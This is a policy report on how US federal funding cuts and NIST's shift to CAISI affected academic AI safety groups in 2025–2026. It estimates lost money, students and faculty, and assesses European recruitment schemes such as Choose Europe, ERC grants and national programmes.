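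NIST kept its budget but lost staff. In early March 2025 it dismissed 73 probationary employees, most of them recently hired or promoted, and others left through the government's resignation and early retirement offers. A university collaboration can end when NIST loses the AI measurement specialist who runs it, even if the money is still available.

NIST's work on AI safety also changed direction. NIST had started the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to study and test the risks of advanced models. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had dropped AI safety and fairness from the tasks in a new agreement for members of the institute's consortium, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to serve as the industry's main contact in government and to test models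 for national security risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

The change affected the two senses of AI safety differently. Testing for dangerous capabilities, which is part of AI safety in the narrow sense, remained one of CAISI's main tasks, but the government no longer wanted the consortium to work on fairness. A university group that measures whether a model can help someone build a weapon therefore still had an obvious partner at NIST, while a group studying discrimination by hiring software had lost its partner there. NIST could still support research on such discrimination through TRAILS.

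### The AI Action Plan and research on interpretability

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which is mostly about building AI faster and exporting it. One section, however, calls for research that counts as AI safety in the narrow sense. According to the plan, even experts often can't explain why a language model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake.

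The plan recommends a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) with help from CAISI and NSF. It also recommends making these subjects priorities in the government's next plan for AI research, and proposes events at which academics would test AI systems for faults. It directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks. The plan thus favours the technical core of AI safety and rejects some subjects that belong to the field only in the broad sense, much as NSF's terminations had three months earlier.

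It recommends actions but assigns no money to them. The agencies would have to pay for the joint programme from their own budgets, and the administration was asking Congress to halve NSF's. It is unclear whether the programme has made any awards.

Some earlier federal projects have similar aims. DARPA began a programme called AI Quantified in 2024 to find mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and can't do, which is close to the original aim of SLES. Six days after the plan came out, NSF announced new funding for its AI institutes, including $20 million for one at Brown University on trustworthy AI assistants, with mental health as an early focus. This is AI safety in the broad sense, and the award was large by university standards. NSF takes many months to choose an institute, so the plan can't have been the reason for the award.

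## How much did academic AI safety groups lose in money and people?

Nobody has published a figure for the money or people that academic AI safety groups lost, under either definition of AI safety. The closest measurements cover computer science as a whole. In a March 2025 survey, nearly a quarter of the departments recruiting faculty reported a full or partial hiring freeze, and new doctoral enrolment fell by 15% that autumn. The cuts probably explain part of the fall in enrolment, but no study has separated their effect from other causes.

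### A worked example

The two groups in this example are invented. Each has $2 million a year, of which Group A gets 70% from federal agencies and Group B gets 10%. The government stops half of each group's federal money for nine months. Their universities replace a third of the missing money from their own funds, which is known as bridge funding. The formula for the loss is:

Loss = annual budget × federal share × share of federal money stopped × (months stopped ÷ 12) × (1 − share bridged)

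| | Group A (70% federal) | Group B (10% federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money per year | $1,400,000 | $200,000 |
| Half of it, stopped for nine months | $525,000 | $75,000 |
| Bridge funding | $175,000 | $25,000 |
| Loss | $350,000 | $50,000 |

*Research Funding @ US Universities* (Duraisamy, 2026) puts the cost of a doctoral student at the University of Michigan at close to $110,000 a year, or about $82,500 for nine months. A postdoctoral researcher would cost $112,500 for nine months, assuming $150,000 a year. Group A has therefore lost the money for one postdoc and almost three students. Group B has lost about 60% of the cost of one student, an amount it could probably save elsewhere.

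A stoppage can realistically last nine months. NSF terminated grants at Northwestern University in spring 2025, and many of the projects were still stalled in December, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Stuck in limbo* (2025). The university's settlement with the government had not restored the grants that NSF ended for conflicting with its new priorities.

Doubling the budget, the federal share, the share stopped or the number of months doubles the loss, so the input that varies most in practice matters most. The next table shows how Group A's loss changes when one input changes at a time, mostly using cases from 2025.

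| Input | Range | Group A's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Time stopped | Two weeks (NSF grants at UCLA) to nine months | $18,000 to $350,000 |
| Federal share | 10% to 70% (the two invented groups) | $50,000 to $350,000 |
| Share bridged | 80% (one Harvard faculty's offer) to nothing | $105,000 to $525,000 |
| Share of federal money stopped | One of three equal grants to 75% (NSF grants at Harvard) | $233,000 to $525,000 |

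Losses depend most on how long a stoppage lasts, and a group can lose almost 20 times as much in a long one as in a short one. When two groups face the same freeze, the difference in their losses usually depends most on what share of each group's funding is federal.

The formula gives only a rough estimate. It overstates the loss if the agency later lets the lab spend the money it missed. It can also understate the harm, since a student who leaves during a stoppage may not come back. The formula gives zero lost jobs for a two-week suspension, but one UCLA professor lost a prospective student because of one.

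The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which relies mainly on donors, resembles Group B, and other groups working on AI safety in the narrow sense may too. *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants*, a forum post, urges university researchers in the field to spend much more time on such applications. This suggests that they held few federal grants, though the post is one person's impression.

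Computing departments as a whole had more to lose. Thomas Conte of Georgia Tech's College of Computing estimates in *Universities Take Strategic Steps in the Face of Uncertain Funding*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the college could lose up to a quarter of its funding if every announced change took effect. The college had spent $41 million on research the year before, so the loss would have been about $10 million. The worst case did not happen, because Congress rejected the deepest cuts and courts blocked the cap on indirect costs.

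### Doctoral students

The number of new computer science doctoral students at 63 computing departments, all but two of them in the United States, fell from about 1,700 in 2024 to 1,446 in 2025. These figures come from the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of its annual Taulbee survey. The survey does not count AI safety students separately. If 2% of the roughly 250 missing students would have worked on AI safety in the narrow sense, which is only a guess, these departments lost about five future AI safety researchers that year.

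A shortage of applicants doesn't explain the fall. Between 2022 and 2025, applications rose by 44% among domestic students and 88% among international ones.

Departments responded to the uncertainty in different ways. Magdalena Balazinska, who directs the University of Washington's computer science school, told Communications of the ACM that the school had become more cautious about admissions and had a waiting list because it couldn't be certain of supporting more students. The University of Illinois, where researchers hold several Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) awards, had mostly finished choosing its students before the administration announced the changes, and it withdrew no offers. Nancy Amato, who heads its computing school, said that federal money paid for the research assistantships of more than 300 students there. At Caltech, some professors held back, but overall admissions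 were similar to the previous year's.

Nobody has counted the Ph.D. offers in computing that universities withdrew. *Students in limbo as funding fears prompt universities to rescind Ph.D. offers* (WXXI News, 2025) reports that three universities deferred or rescinded offers to one chemistry student, Alexander Cikanek, each citing federal funding. But such cases may have been rare. When the American Institute of Physics surveyed physics and astronomy departments that spring, only three chairs had rescinded an offer. Some chairs had removed the promise of funding for the whole degree from their offer letters.

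Universities could also reduce their intake before making formal offers. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *This Year’s Ph.D. Admissions Cycle Is Leaving Students in the Lurch* reports that some professors were told to cut graduate admissions, in some cases by more than a third.

Across all fields, 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal (2026). The Taulbee figures for computing stop at autumn 2025, so they don't show whether computing admissions also fell.

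Smaller intakes take years to affect the supply of researchers. The 63 departments still had a record 10,056 computer science doctoral students in 2025. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* predicts that the fall in admissions will lead to fewer PhD graduates in the early 2030s.

NSF also cut its graduate research fellowships. These pay students directly instead of through a professor's grant, so even a donor-funded AI safety group could lose a student to the cuts. Zhang reports that NSF awarded 1,000 fellowships in spring 2025, compared with more than 2,000 in every year since 2021. NSF added about 500 that June. These figures cover all fields.

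In April 2025, NSF also cancelled 12 postdoctoral fellowships and 65 CAREER grants, which go to early-career faculty. One researcher wrote on social media that he had lost a postdoctoral offer because NSF terminated the grant funding it.

### Hiring and layoffs

The Computing Research Association's *Computing Research News* (2025) reports that 134 leaders replied to a mid-March 2025 survey of 243 computing departments. Of those who had started a search for new faculty, 23% reported a full or partial hiring freeze. Nineteen institutions had paused some or all of their open positions, which removed about 50 tenure-track posts and 20 teaching posts. Another institution had no formal freeze, "just vibes coming down from campus leadership that we should pull back".

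The survey took place before the April terminations and most of the university-wide freezes, so later surveys might have found more pauses. But departments with a problem to report may have been more likely to reply. Harvard, Washington and Pittsburgh announced university-wide hiring freezes, according to WBHM's *Universities across the U.S. freeze hiring*. Caltech's computing department, by contrast, was making more faculty offers than usual.

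Computing departments had fewer professors by the next Taulbee survey. At 89 departments, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% between 2024 and 2025, associate professors by 1.1% and full professors by 5.4%, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. This was the first time since at least 2020 that all three fell together.

Hiring freezes don't seem to have been the main reason posts went unfilled. Of the reasons departments gave, 46% were that candidates had turned down the offer, and only 7% were that the department was leaving the post vacant for administrative reasons, the category closest to a freeze. These answers may leave out posts that universities froze before recruitment began. Departments also planned to have 11.5% more assistant professors a year later, so most did not expect a long decline.

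No survey counts layoffs in computing departments. A lab can also shrink without laying anyone off, by letting a postdoc's contract run out or not replacing a student who graduates. Higher Ed Dive reports that tenured faculty hiring across all fields surged in 2025, and that colleges short of money often make their deepest cuts in facilities, finance and general administration. Of the 1,515 new computing PhDs from US universities whose outcomes the Taulbee survey recorded in 2025, 11 were unemployed.

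Median research spending from external sources also rose by 16% at 57 US computing departments, from $8.6 million to $10.0 million, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. The biggest spenders accounted for much of the increase, while spending barely changed at the departments that spent the least.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in computing research, but it is little evidence of how AI safety groups fared. The total includes money from companies and donors, and labs were still spending grants from earlier years, so the fall in new NSF awards will take longer to show up. A department's total could also rise while one safety group within it lost its main grant.

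### What researchers have said

No professor of AI safety in the narrow sense is known to have given a first-hand account of losing money, students or postdocs because of the cuts. Among professors of AI safety in the broad sense, Casey Fiesler has given the clearest account. She told Miller and Zimmer that losing her AI literacy grant was "a total surprise".

The lack of testimony is only weak evidence that the field was not harmed, because AI safety is a small field and researchers may not want to draw attention to their grants. When NSF put new awards to four universities on hold in 2026, the affected researchers were reluctant to speak to Nature's reporters, according to Scientific American.

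Researchers in other areas of AI have described how labs lose people. In *Trump's budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn* (Goldman, 2025), Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, who studies AI in health care among other subjects, expected the cuts to push more doctoral students and postdocs into industry, though he said his own research would continue. Universities often pay only a small part of these students' and postdocs' salaries, sometimes just 5% to 10%, and grants pay the rest. At Georgia Tech, Conte said that some doctoral students had wondered whether their thesis topics were still allowed. Lists of terminated grants don't show when a student drops a fairness project for that reason.

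*Existential dread* (Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe, 2026), a survey in physics, gives a fuller picture of these harms. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked 55 associate professors, 101 graduate students and postdocs, and 152 undergraduates to rate and describe the effect of the funding changes on their research. Some people skipped one or both questions.

In each group, more than half of those who gave a rating called the effect negative or very negative. They most often mentioned job insecurity, worry about future funding and the loss of existing funding. One professor, unsure of being able to pay for a whole PhD, had stopped taking new students and postdocs for the year. Some graduate students had to teach to make up for lost research pay. Others described severe stress, and broken equipment that the lab couldn't afford to repair quickly. Only a few people worried about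 project delays, and none reported publishing less.

These results can't show how common such harm was in AI safety, because the samples were not random and there was no comparison group unaffected by the cuts. The students and postdocs had all registered for conferences for women and gender minorities in physics. Sundstrom and colleagues also note that AI is at less risk of cuts than many other subjects. The professors' ratings may still be relevant to donor-funded AI safety groups, because the professors all had large grants from a private foundation and yet gave the most negative ratings of the three groups. They also answered first, when the uncertainty was greatest, which may explain part of the difference.

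### Other explanations for the decline

AI companies were already hiring many researchers away from universities before 2025. The share of new computing PhDs from US universities who went into industry fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. The cuts may have contributed to the rise, but the share was still below its 2022 level.

Companies recruited far more new PhDs than established professors. Only 7.5% of the faculty departures that departments reported in 2025 were to industry, while 39% were retirements and 38% were moves to other academic posts. AI safety academics may be more likely to leave for industry, because the leading AI companies employ their own safety researchers and pay much more than universities.

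The cost of computing is another possible cause, since a group that spends more on processors has less left for salaries. No survey has measured this trade-off in AI safety groups. It probably doesn't explain a 15% fall in one year, because the cost of AI experiments had been rising for a long time. People have become more expensive too. Duraisamy paid about $70,000 a year for a doctoral student in 2013, when an $800,000 grant would have supported almost four students for three years, compared with fewer than two and a half today.

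Even if their funding was secure, some departments may have admitted fewer new doctoral students because they already had a record number to support.

Visa rules may also have contributed. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of 2025 International Student Admissions* found that visa barriers were the leading reason international students declined offers, although doctoral acceptances held steady or rose. In the Council's *2026 International Flash Survey Brief*, 43% of responses cited trouble obtaining or keeping funding as a reason for declining an offer.

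### A comparison that could isolate the effect

A researcher could separate the effect of a funding freeze from these other causes by comparing similar groups at universities with and without a freeze, before and after it began. Suppose the average group started with ten students and postdocs, and a year later had eight at universities with a freeze and nine at the others. The freeze would then account for the loss of one person per group, not two. Company recruitment, computing costs and visa rules affect both sets of groups, so their effects would largely cancel out.

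Comparing groups within each university that had its funding frozen would also help check the result. If the freeze caused the losses, groups like the invented Group A should have shrunk more than groups like Group B, and losses should be greater where the freeze lasted longer.

Frozen universities would need to be carefully matched with the universities they are compared to, because seven of the eight are private, and private universities may have cut back more for other reasons. In April 2025, physics and astronomy chairs expected first-year doctoral enrolment to fall by 25% at private institutions and 7% at public ones, according to Physics Today's *Funding uncertainties muddle graduate admissions*. Comparing Harvard with a public university could therefore exaggerate the effect of the freeze. Harvard's wealth could also make the effect look smaller, because it could afford more bridge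 funding than most universities.

Even a well-matched comparison would measure only the extra harm from a freeze. Unfrozen universities also won fewer NSF awards and became more cautious about hiring, and the comparison would subtract those losses along with the effects of other causes. The narrow field also has too few university groups for a reliable average, so a study would probably have to start with all machine-learning groups and check whether the safety groups among them fared differently. No one has published such a study, but much of the data exists. Archived lab websites often list each group's students and postdocs, and Grant Witness records which grants the government stopped.

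## What did European recruitment programmes offer, and who responded?

On 5 May 2025, less than three weeks after NSF sent its first termination notices, the European Union launched Choose Europe for Science, which pays for researchers to work in Europe. Most of the money goes through the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers in every field, and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA), the EU's programme for research training and mobility. In the next round of the ERC's three main grant schemes, applications from US-based researchers more than doubled, to 347. By early December 2026, two of the three schemes had announced their winners, 29 of whom were based in the US.

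National and regional programmes selected more than 1,500 people, not all of them from the US, but only 340 came through schemes that governments launched or reinforced in 2025. All these figures cover science as a whole, without a breakdown for AI safety.

### How much of the money was new?

At the launch of Choose Europe, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised €500 million for 2025 to 2027, about 3% of the ERC's 2021 to 2027 budget of more than €16 billion (Fortune, 2025). By early 2026 the total had reached nearly €900 million, according to *Over 100 national and regional initiatives aim to attract global research talent* (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). On 3 December 2026 von der Leyen added €700 million for the ERC, bringing the total to €1.85 billion (The Brussels Times, *EU triples research funding to €1.85b as global scientists flock to EU*).

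The table breaks down that total. The later sums come from Mediafax's *Mai mulți bani pentru cercetători în Europa*, a Romanian news report.

| Component | Amount | What it pays for | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original package, May 2025 | €500 million | ERC relocation money, larger ERC grants and a €22.5 million MSCA pilot | New to the ERC |
| ERA Chairs | €240 million | Leading scientists for regions with weaker research | Existing scheme, existing EU research budget |
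| Second round of the MSCA pilot | €51 million | Postdoctoral posts | New scheme, existing EU research budget |
| Research infrastructure | €82 million | Research facilities | Unclear |
| MSCA top-up, October 2026 | Over €210 million | Existing fellowships and doctoral networks | Extra money for old schemes |
| ERC top-up, December 2026 | €700 million | Larger grants, relocation and early-career grants | Announced as extra |
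| Other measures | About €67 million (the remainder) | Not itemised | Unclear |

The Brussels Times' *New €210m ERC Plus scheme aims to bolster EU’s frontier research ambitions* reports that the ERC described an €874 million package in June 2026. The first four rows total €873 million, so they almost certainly make up that package.

The evidence for new money is strongest for the original €500 million. pharmaphorum's *EU joins the bid to court beleaguered US scientists* described it as additional to Horizon Europe, the EU's €95.5 billion research programme for 2021 to 2027. The ERC's Scientific Council welcomed it as "substantial additional budget", according to ERA Portal Austria (2025). But that phrase would also fit money moved to the ERC from another part of Horizon Europe, and it is unclear where the Commission found the €500 million.

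ERA Chairs are the clearest case of relabelling. The scheme is more than a decade old, and the new call is part of Horizon Europe's ordinary 2026–2027 work programme. The Commission added the call to Choose Europe three weeks after that initiative's launch, at first with €230 million, according to EURAXESS Netherlands' *New additions to the ‘Choose Europe for science’ initiative* (2025). The second round of the MSCA pilot comes from the same work programme. Together they account for about €290 million, a third of the €874 million. The EU would have spent that money on research anyway, though perhaps not on recruitment.

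The MSCA top-up of October 2026 is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions* (2026) says the money will support more than 700 additional researchers. But it funds fellowships and doctoral networks that existed long before 2025, and these are open to a postdoc moving from Spain to Sweden as well as to someone leaving the US.

Even the enlarged total is small beside US spending. At May 2025 exchange rates, €1.85 billion over three years is about $2.1 billion, or $700 million a year. NSF's appropriation for fiscal year 2026 was more than 12 times that annual figure. The $1.4 billion that NSF reportedly kept from its ordinary grant programmes that year is about two-thirds of the whole European package.

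### What a researcher could apply for

Researchers of any nationality can apply for European Research Council grants, together with a European university or institute that agrees to host the project. Panels judge proposals on scientific excellence alone. Starting Grants give early-career researchers up to €1.5 million over five years. Consolidator Grants are for mid-career researchers, and Advanced Grants give established researchers up to €2.5 million.

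Researchers based outside Europe can request up to €2 million in additional funding to move their laboratory or team, according to the European Research Council's *The first ERC Plus Grant competition opens*. The limit was €1 million until 2025. The money covers start-up costs such as salaries, equipment and access to large facilities. Researchers can use it to move to EU countries or countries associated with the ERC's part of Horizon Europe, including the UK and Switzerland. A machine-learning researcher leaving Princeton for Zurich with a Starting Grant could therefore request up to €3.5 million over five years, compared with the $800,000 over three years in the earlier example of an imaginary US lab.

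ERC Plus Grants are larger still, at up to €7 million. According to Agence Europe's *Call for proposals for research projects aimed at attracting talented scientists* (2026), they run for four to seven years, and the ERC expected to award about 30 from a budget of €210 million. The ERC pays each grant as a lump sum, which includes a flat 25% of most direct costs to cover the host's indirect costs. If that rate applied to all direct costs, a €7 million grant would give the research team €5.6 million and the host €1.4 million.

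The first ERC Plus competition opened in June 2026 and had received 198 proposals when it closed on 2 September. If the ERC funds 30, about 15% of applicants will succeed. ERA Portal Austria's *ERC receives 198 proposals for new funding scheme* (2026) gives spring 2027 as the expected date for results. ERC Plus, the best-known part of Choose Europe, will therefore have moved nobody in its first year and a half. It is also open to scientists already in Europe, so some of the grants will probably go to people who were not thinking of leaving.

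### The MSCA pilot, from call to job

The MSCA pilot funds postdocs, but they can't apply to the EU directly. Universities and other organisations apply, then recruit and train them. Hosts must commit to employing the postdocs after the EU-funded phase ends, according to *Choose Europe for Science 2025*, a page from NKS MSC, the programme's German contact point.

The first call closed on 3 December 2025 with 58 proposals from institutions in 18 countries. The EU's research agency found 49 eligible, and in spring 2026 the Commission chose 16 to fund. The European Commission's *MSCA funds 16 projects to strengthen long-term research careers in Europe* reports that organisations in nine countries coordinate the projects, with 84 partners across 25 countries. The Commission expected hosts to sign their grant agreements in June and July 2026 and the first projects to start in August.

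Hosts were to advertise the first posts on EURAXESS, the EU's website for research jobs, between September 2026 and early 2027. No count of the posts advertised or filled since September has been found, and the Commission hasn't said how many there will be. In the second round, each funded organisation must recruit at least three postdocs, according to Dementia Researcher's *MSCA Choose Europe for Science 2027* (2026). If the same minimum applies to the first round, the 16 projects will create at least 48 posts.

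A postdoc whose US grant ended in April 2025 would have waited at least 17 months for the first job advertisement, and longer to be paid. Few people can go that long without a salary, so the pilot better suits someone planning a move than someone who has just lost a job. Its second round, with €51.25 million, opens on 8 December 2026 and closes on 6 April 2027. If it follows the same timetable, the next posts would appear in early 2028.

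### Applications and awards

Published figures on the response often mix different groups. Some cover only researchers based in the US, while others cover everyone outside the EU and the countries associated with Horizon Europe. News reports also mention rising applications alongside rising awards, although more than nine in ten applicants are rejected.

The US application totals below come from Science|Business' *The European Research Council has received almost 350 proposals from US-based scientists*. The earlier figure for Starting Grants comes from Bonini's *EU allocates 705 million euros to research excellence* (2026), and the Consolidator figures were calculated by subtraction. The figures for all applicants from outside Europe come from The Brussels Times' *EU offers 101 funding schemes to attract global research talent* (2026), except those for Advanced Grants. The Advanced Grant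 figures for these applicants and for winners come from Times Higher Education's *Sharp rise in ERC advanced grant applications from outside Europe* (2026), and the figures for Starting Grant winners come from its *More US researchers secure ERC grants as success rate falls* (2026). Each cell gives the latest round for which all the figures are available, with the previous round in brackets.

| ERC scheme | Applicants based in the US | All applicants based outside Europe | Winners based outside Europe | Of these, based in the US |
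|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting Grants (results September 2026) | 169 (116) | 246 (159) | 21 of 421 (11 of 478) | 20 |
| Consolidator Grants (2026 call) | 64 (19) | 115 (50) | Results pending | Results pending |
| Advanced Grants (results June 2026) | 114 (23) | 164 (44) | 13 of 319 (4) | 9 |
| Total | 347 (158) | 525 (253) | 34 so far | 29 so far |

In January 2026 the Commission gave slightly different totals for Advanced Grants, with 168 applicants from outside Europe, up from 45 a year earlier. The discrepancy between the two sets of totals is too small to affect any conclusion.

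Senior researchers responded most strongly. Applications from US-based researchers rose almost fivefold for Advanced Grants and by 46% for Starting Grants. An established professor can probably bring a reputation and a tested research programme to a new country more easily than an assistant professor can, but the number of senior applicants also started from a very low base of 23.

Applicants from outside Europe succeeded nearly as often as applicants overall. Their success rate was 8.5% in the latest Starting Grants, compared with 8.8% for all applicants, and 7.9% in the Advanced Grants, compared with 9.6%. The number of winners from outside Europe rose mainly because more people applied from there. Their success rate in the Starting Grants also rose, from 6.9% the year before, while the overall rate fell from 12.2%. So few of them won that a handful of decisions could explain the increase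 in their success rate.

The ERC offers poor odds to someone leaving the US because grants have become scarce. NSF was funding about 19% of proposals before the proposed cuts for fiscal year 2027, more than twice the ERC's rate. ERC grants are larger and last longer, but most applicants would get nothing. Despite Choose Europe, the budget for the Starting Grant round with results in 2026 was €705 million, down from €761 million in the previous round.

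Only seven of the 13 Advanced Grant winners from outside Europe asked for the extra relocation money, and the other six presumably planned to come without it. The extra money might have influenced some of the seven, but they could move only if they won the grant itself.

The ERC's Synergy Grants fund teams of two to four researchers and allow one lead researcher per team to stay outside Europe, so US participation in them doesn't show how many people left the US. That participation rose from 12 to 21 in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *US representation almost doubles among ERC team grant winners* (2025). In the next round, US institutions took part in 12 of 48 projects, according to The Brussels Times' *€500m in EU research grants targets big questions with global collaboration*.

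### Why did applications rise?

Applications from US-based researchers for the three main schemes rose by 120%, compared with 17% for all applicants, according to Briefly's *US grant applicants surge at prestigious European research agency*. A general rise in demand could not produce a difference that large, and US politics is an obvious reason for it. However, the larger relocation grants and the publicity around Choose Europe came at the same time, so it isn't possible to say how much of the increase came from the cuts and how much from Europe's offer.

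The ERC received 7,710 proposals for its 2027 Starting Grants, 60% more than the year before, but this increase is harder to interpret than earlier figures because the ERC had also widened eligibility. Researchers could previously apply between two and seven years after their doctorate, but can now apply from graduation until ten years afterwards, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. Mari Moora, a vice-rector at the University of Tartu and former ERC evaluator, also attributes the increase to AI-written proposals. She had to review many more applications that she thought AI had largely written, and found them dull and short of original ideas.

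Applications from outside Europe rose by 41.5% in the same competition, compared with 60% overall. If both percentages use the same base year, applications grew faster within Europe than outside it, and the share of applicants from outside Europe fell from about 5.1% to about 4.5%. The number of US applicants probably still rose, but the overall increase is a poor measure of Europe's appeal to US researchers.

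Among the other ERC schemes, Synergy Grant proposals rose by 34% in 2026, to 957. Advanced Grant proposals rose by only 4% from the year before, to 3,458, and Consolidator Grant proposals fell slightly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. These totals include applicants from all countries.

The 2026 call for MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships drew a record 21,627 applications, twice as many as two years earlier. Applications from outside the European research system rose by 149% over that period and made up more than 40% of the total, or at least 8,600. That figure combines every country outside the system, so we can't tell from it how many applicants were leaving the US. The European Commission expected to fund about 1,600 projects, or roughly 7% of applications, before the October top-up (*MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives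 record number of 21,627 applications*, 2026).

Many of the US-based applicants may be Europeans going home. Kieron Flanagan, a science policy researcher at the University of Manchester, suspects that many of the senior ones were born or trained in Europe and are using the European Research Council (ERC) to escape the US system. The ERC doesn't routinely publish applicants' nationalities, so outsiders can't check. *ERC Starting Grants*, the council's announcement of the 2026 grants, slightly supports his suspicion by mentioning "several European researchers" among those who will now move to Europe.

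Europeans who return home are still a loss to the US if they would otherwise have stayed. But if Flanagan is right, fewer researchers are likely to move than the size of the US research workforce suggests, because Americans with no ties to Europe have to consider a new language, a lower salary and their family's plans as well as a grant.

### National programmes

EU countries offered 65 schemes to attract and support researchers in May 2025, 101 by January 2026 and more than 110 by December 2026. The Commission values them at at least €1 billion, separate from the €1.85 billion in EU money. By December, about 30 of the schemes had selected more than 1,500 researchers in total. Only 340 of these researchers came through schemes that governments had launched or reinforced in 2025 to attract international talent. The rest, more than three-quarters, won places in older schemes that would probably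 have recruited people anyway.

France's results show the clearest response from researchers in the US. In February 2026 its Choose France for Science programme announced awards to 46 academics, 41 of them moving from the US, according to Semafor's *EU looks to poach US scientists amid research funding cuts* (2026). Eight of the 41 came from Columbia, one of the universities whose grants the US government had frozen. That share is unlikely to be chance, and the freeze is the obvious explanation. Columbia's long-standing exchange programmes with French universities may also have made the move easier.

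One of the French recruits is Kenneth Long, an American particle physicist who uses machine learning to analyse data. EURAXESS's *From funding to freedom* (2026) quotes the French government as saying he was convinced of the need for stable institutions. As his case shows, a recruit whose work involves AI is not necessarily an AI researcher.

Aix-Marseille University began its own programme, Safe Place for Science, before the EU launched Choose Europe. By January 2026, the Commission had counted about 60 international researchers in the Aix-Marseille programme, but its update doesn't give the number from the US. Reports of the update disagree on whether the university had selected these researchers or was already hosting them, and selection is the safer reading.

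Germany's Global Minds Initiative selected 166 researchers in the second half of 2025, the largest national total, but this figure covers several programmes and all countries of origin. Austria's APART-USA awarded 25 fellowships reserved for researchers coming from the US. In Belgium, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel recruited 12 people from abroad.

The UK is outside the EU and runs its own programme, the Global Talent Fund, which the government announced in June 2025. It gave 12 universities and research institutions £54 million to cover relocation and research costs for five years. The aim was to bring in 60 to 80 researchers, including team members and leaders. In May 2025, pharmaphorum had reported a plan for about ten groups, with AI among the target fields. It is unclear how many researchers have arrived. British universities may gain as much from the ERC as from the fund, since they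 were to host 62 of the 319 Advanced Grant projects in June 2026, more than any other country.

### Is the response large?

A generous estimate of the number of people Europe has recruited through new programmes is 374, made up of 340 from national schemes and 34 ERC winners based outside Europe. That is about one for every 4,000 researchers in the US, which has roughly 1.5 million by the OECD's full-time-equivalent count, most of them in companies. If 300,000 of those work in universities, which is a round assumption, it is about one for every 800 university researchers.

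The true ratio is lower, because many of the 374 came from other countries and some may appear in both groups. Even if all 1,500 people selected by national programmes had come from US universities, the ratio would be about one in 200. These figures exclude people who took ordinary jobs at European universities, whom no one has counted.

The Commission emphasises that the numbers are rising. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, said the decision of 21 Starting Grant winners to leave the US and Canada reflected "Europe’s growing appeal for frontier research". At a conference in Munich in December 2026, von der Leyen called Europe "a real magnet for talent" and cited the growth in applications. Tech.eu's *Choose Europe* (2026) objects that applications measure interest, not whether Europe can attract and keep researchers. The number of ERC winners from outside Europe did rise, from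 15 to 34 across the two schemes, which partly answers the objection. But most of these winners have only just arrived, so the figures can't show whether they will stay.

Researchers who study academic mobility mostly think the schemes are too small. Marek Kwiek of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań calls ERC Plus "a nice gesture" in Times Higher Education's *ERC banks on new ‘super grants’ to attract top researchers* (2026). He estimates that 30 grants a year would eventually support more than 100 lead researchers and hundreds of team members, on a continent with several hundred thousand publishing scientists. He also thinks the underfunding of Europe's universities could make the grants less attractive to their intended recipients.

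Marco Seeber of the University of Agder in Norway sees some symbolic value in ERC Plus but doubts that another grant scheme is the answer. He says that few applicants win grants and that the evidence that ERC funding improves scientific output is mixed. He would prefer structural changes to European research, though these take longer. The Commission started on some of these on 2 December 2026, when it approved a proposal for a European Research Act. The Act would protect scientific freedom in law, speed up visas for researchers who win European grants and require EU countries to recognise each other's doctorates automatically.

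The criticism about size fits the application figures. Europe already has more good applicants than it funds. The Association of ERC Grantees, which lobbies for a larger ERC budget, says that 40% of applicants fail for lack of money rather than quality. More money for ordinary grants would bring in more people from the US, but slowly, because almost all of it would go to researchers already in Europe. If the ERC spent the whole €700 million from December on Starting Grants, it could fund about 420 more at the latest average cost. If the share of winners based outside Europe stayed at its latest level, 21 of those grants would go to them, or more than €33 million for each person who moves.

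That price is misleading if the aim is to strengthen European science, because the other 400 grants also pay for research. But it does show why the €1.85 billion should not be read as a recruitment budget. A scheme reserved for newcomers, such as APART-USA, brings in more people from the US per euro, but it passes over European applicants who may be better.

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, told Times Higher Education that stability was an even bigger draw than the size of the grants for researchers thinking of leaving. Seven years of guaranteed funding is attractive to someone whose three-year grant ended without warning. European funding is less certain after 2027, when Horizon Europe ends. The Commission has proposed almost doubling the programme's budget, but governments and the European Parliament are still negotiating it.

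## Did AI safety researchers move from the United States to Europe?

Public lists of recruits and grant winners include no one who works on AI safety in the narrow sense and left a US university for Europe after the cuts began. One researcher on autonomous systems, now at ETH Zurich, may count in the broad sense, but there is no evidence that the cuts prompted his move. The lists have large gaps, and the field is so small that a count of zero or one would be likely even if its researchers had left at the same rate as researchers in other fields.

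### Counting the recruits

The table covers the programmes described in the previous section. The AI counts for the European Research Council (ERC) are based on project titles, so they are approximate.

| List | Size | From the US | In AI | AI safety researchers known to have come from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose France for Science, to January 2026 | 46 people | 41 | Between 1 and 7 of the first 33, including other digital technology | None |
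| ERC Starting Grants, September 2026, computer science | 22 people | Not listed, about 1 expected | 10 | None |
| ERC Advanced Grants, June 2026, computer science | 16 people | Not listed, fewer than 1 expected | 5 | None |
| MSCA pilot | 16 projects | Recruitment still under way | No list of recruits | No list of recruits |
| APART-USA (Austria) | 25 people | 25 | No breakdown found | None among those named in the press |
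| Global Minds Initiative (Germany) | 166 people | No breakdown found | No breakdown found | No list of names found |
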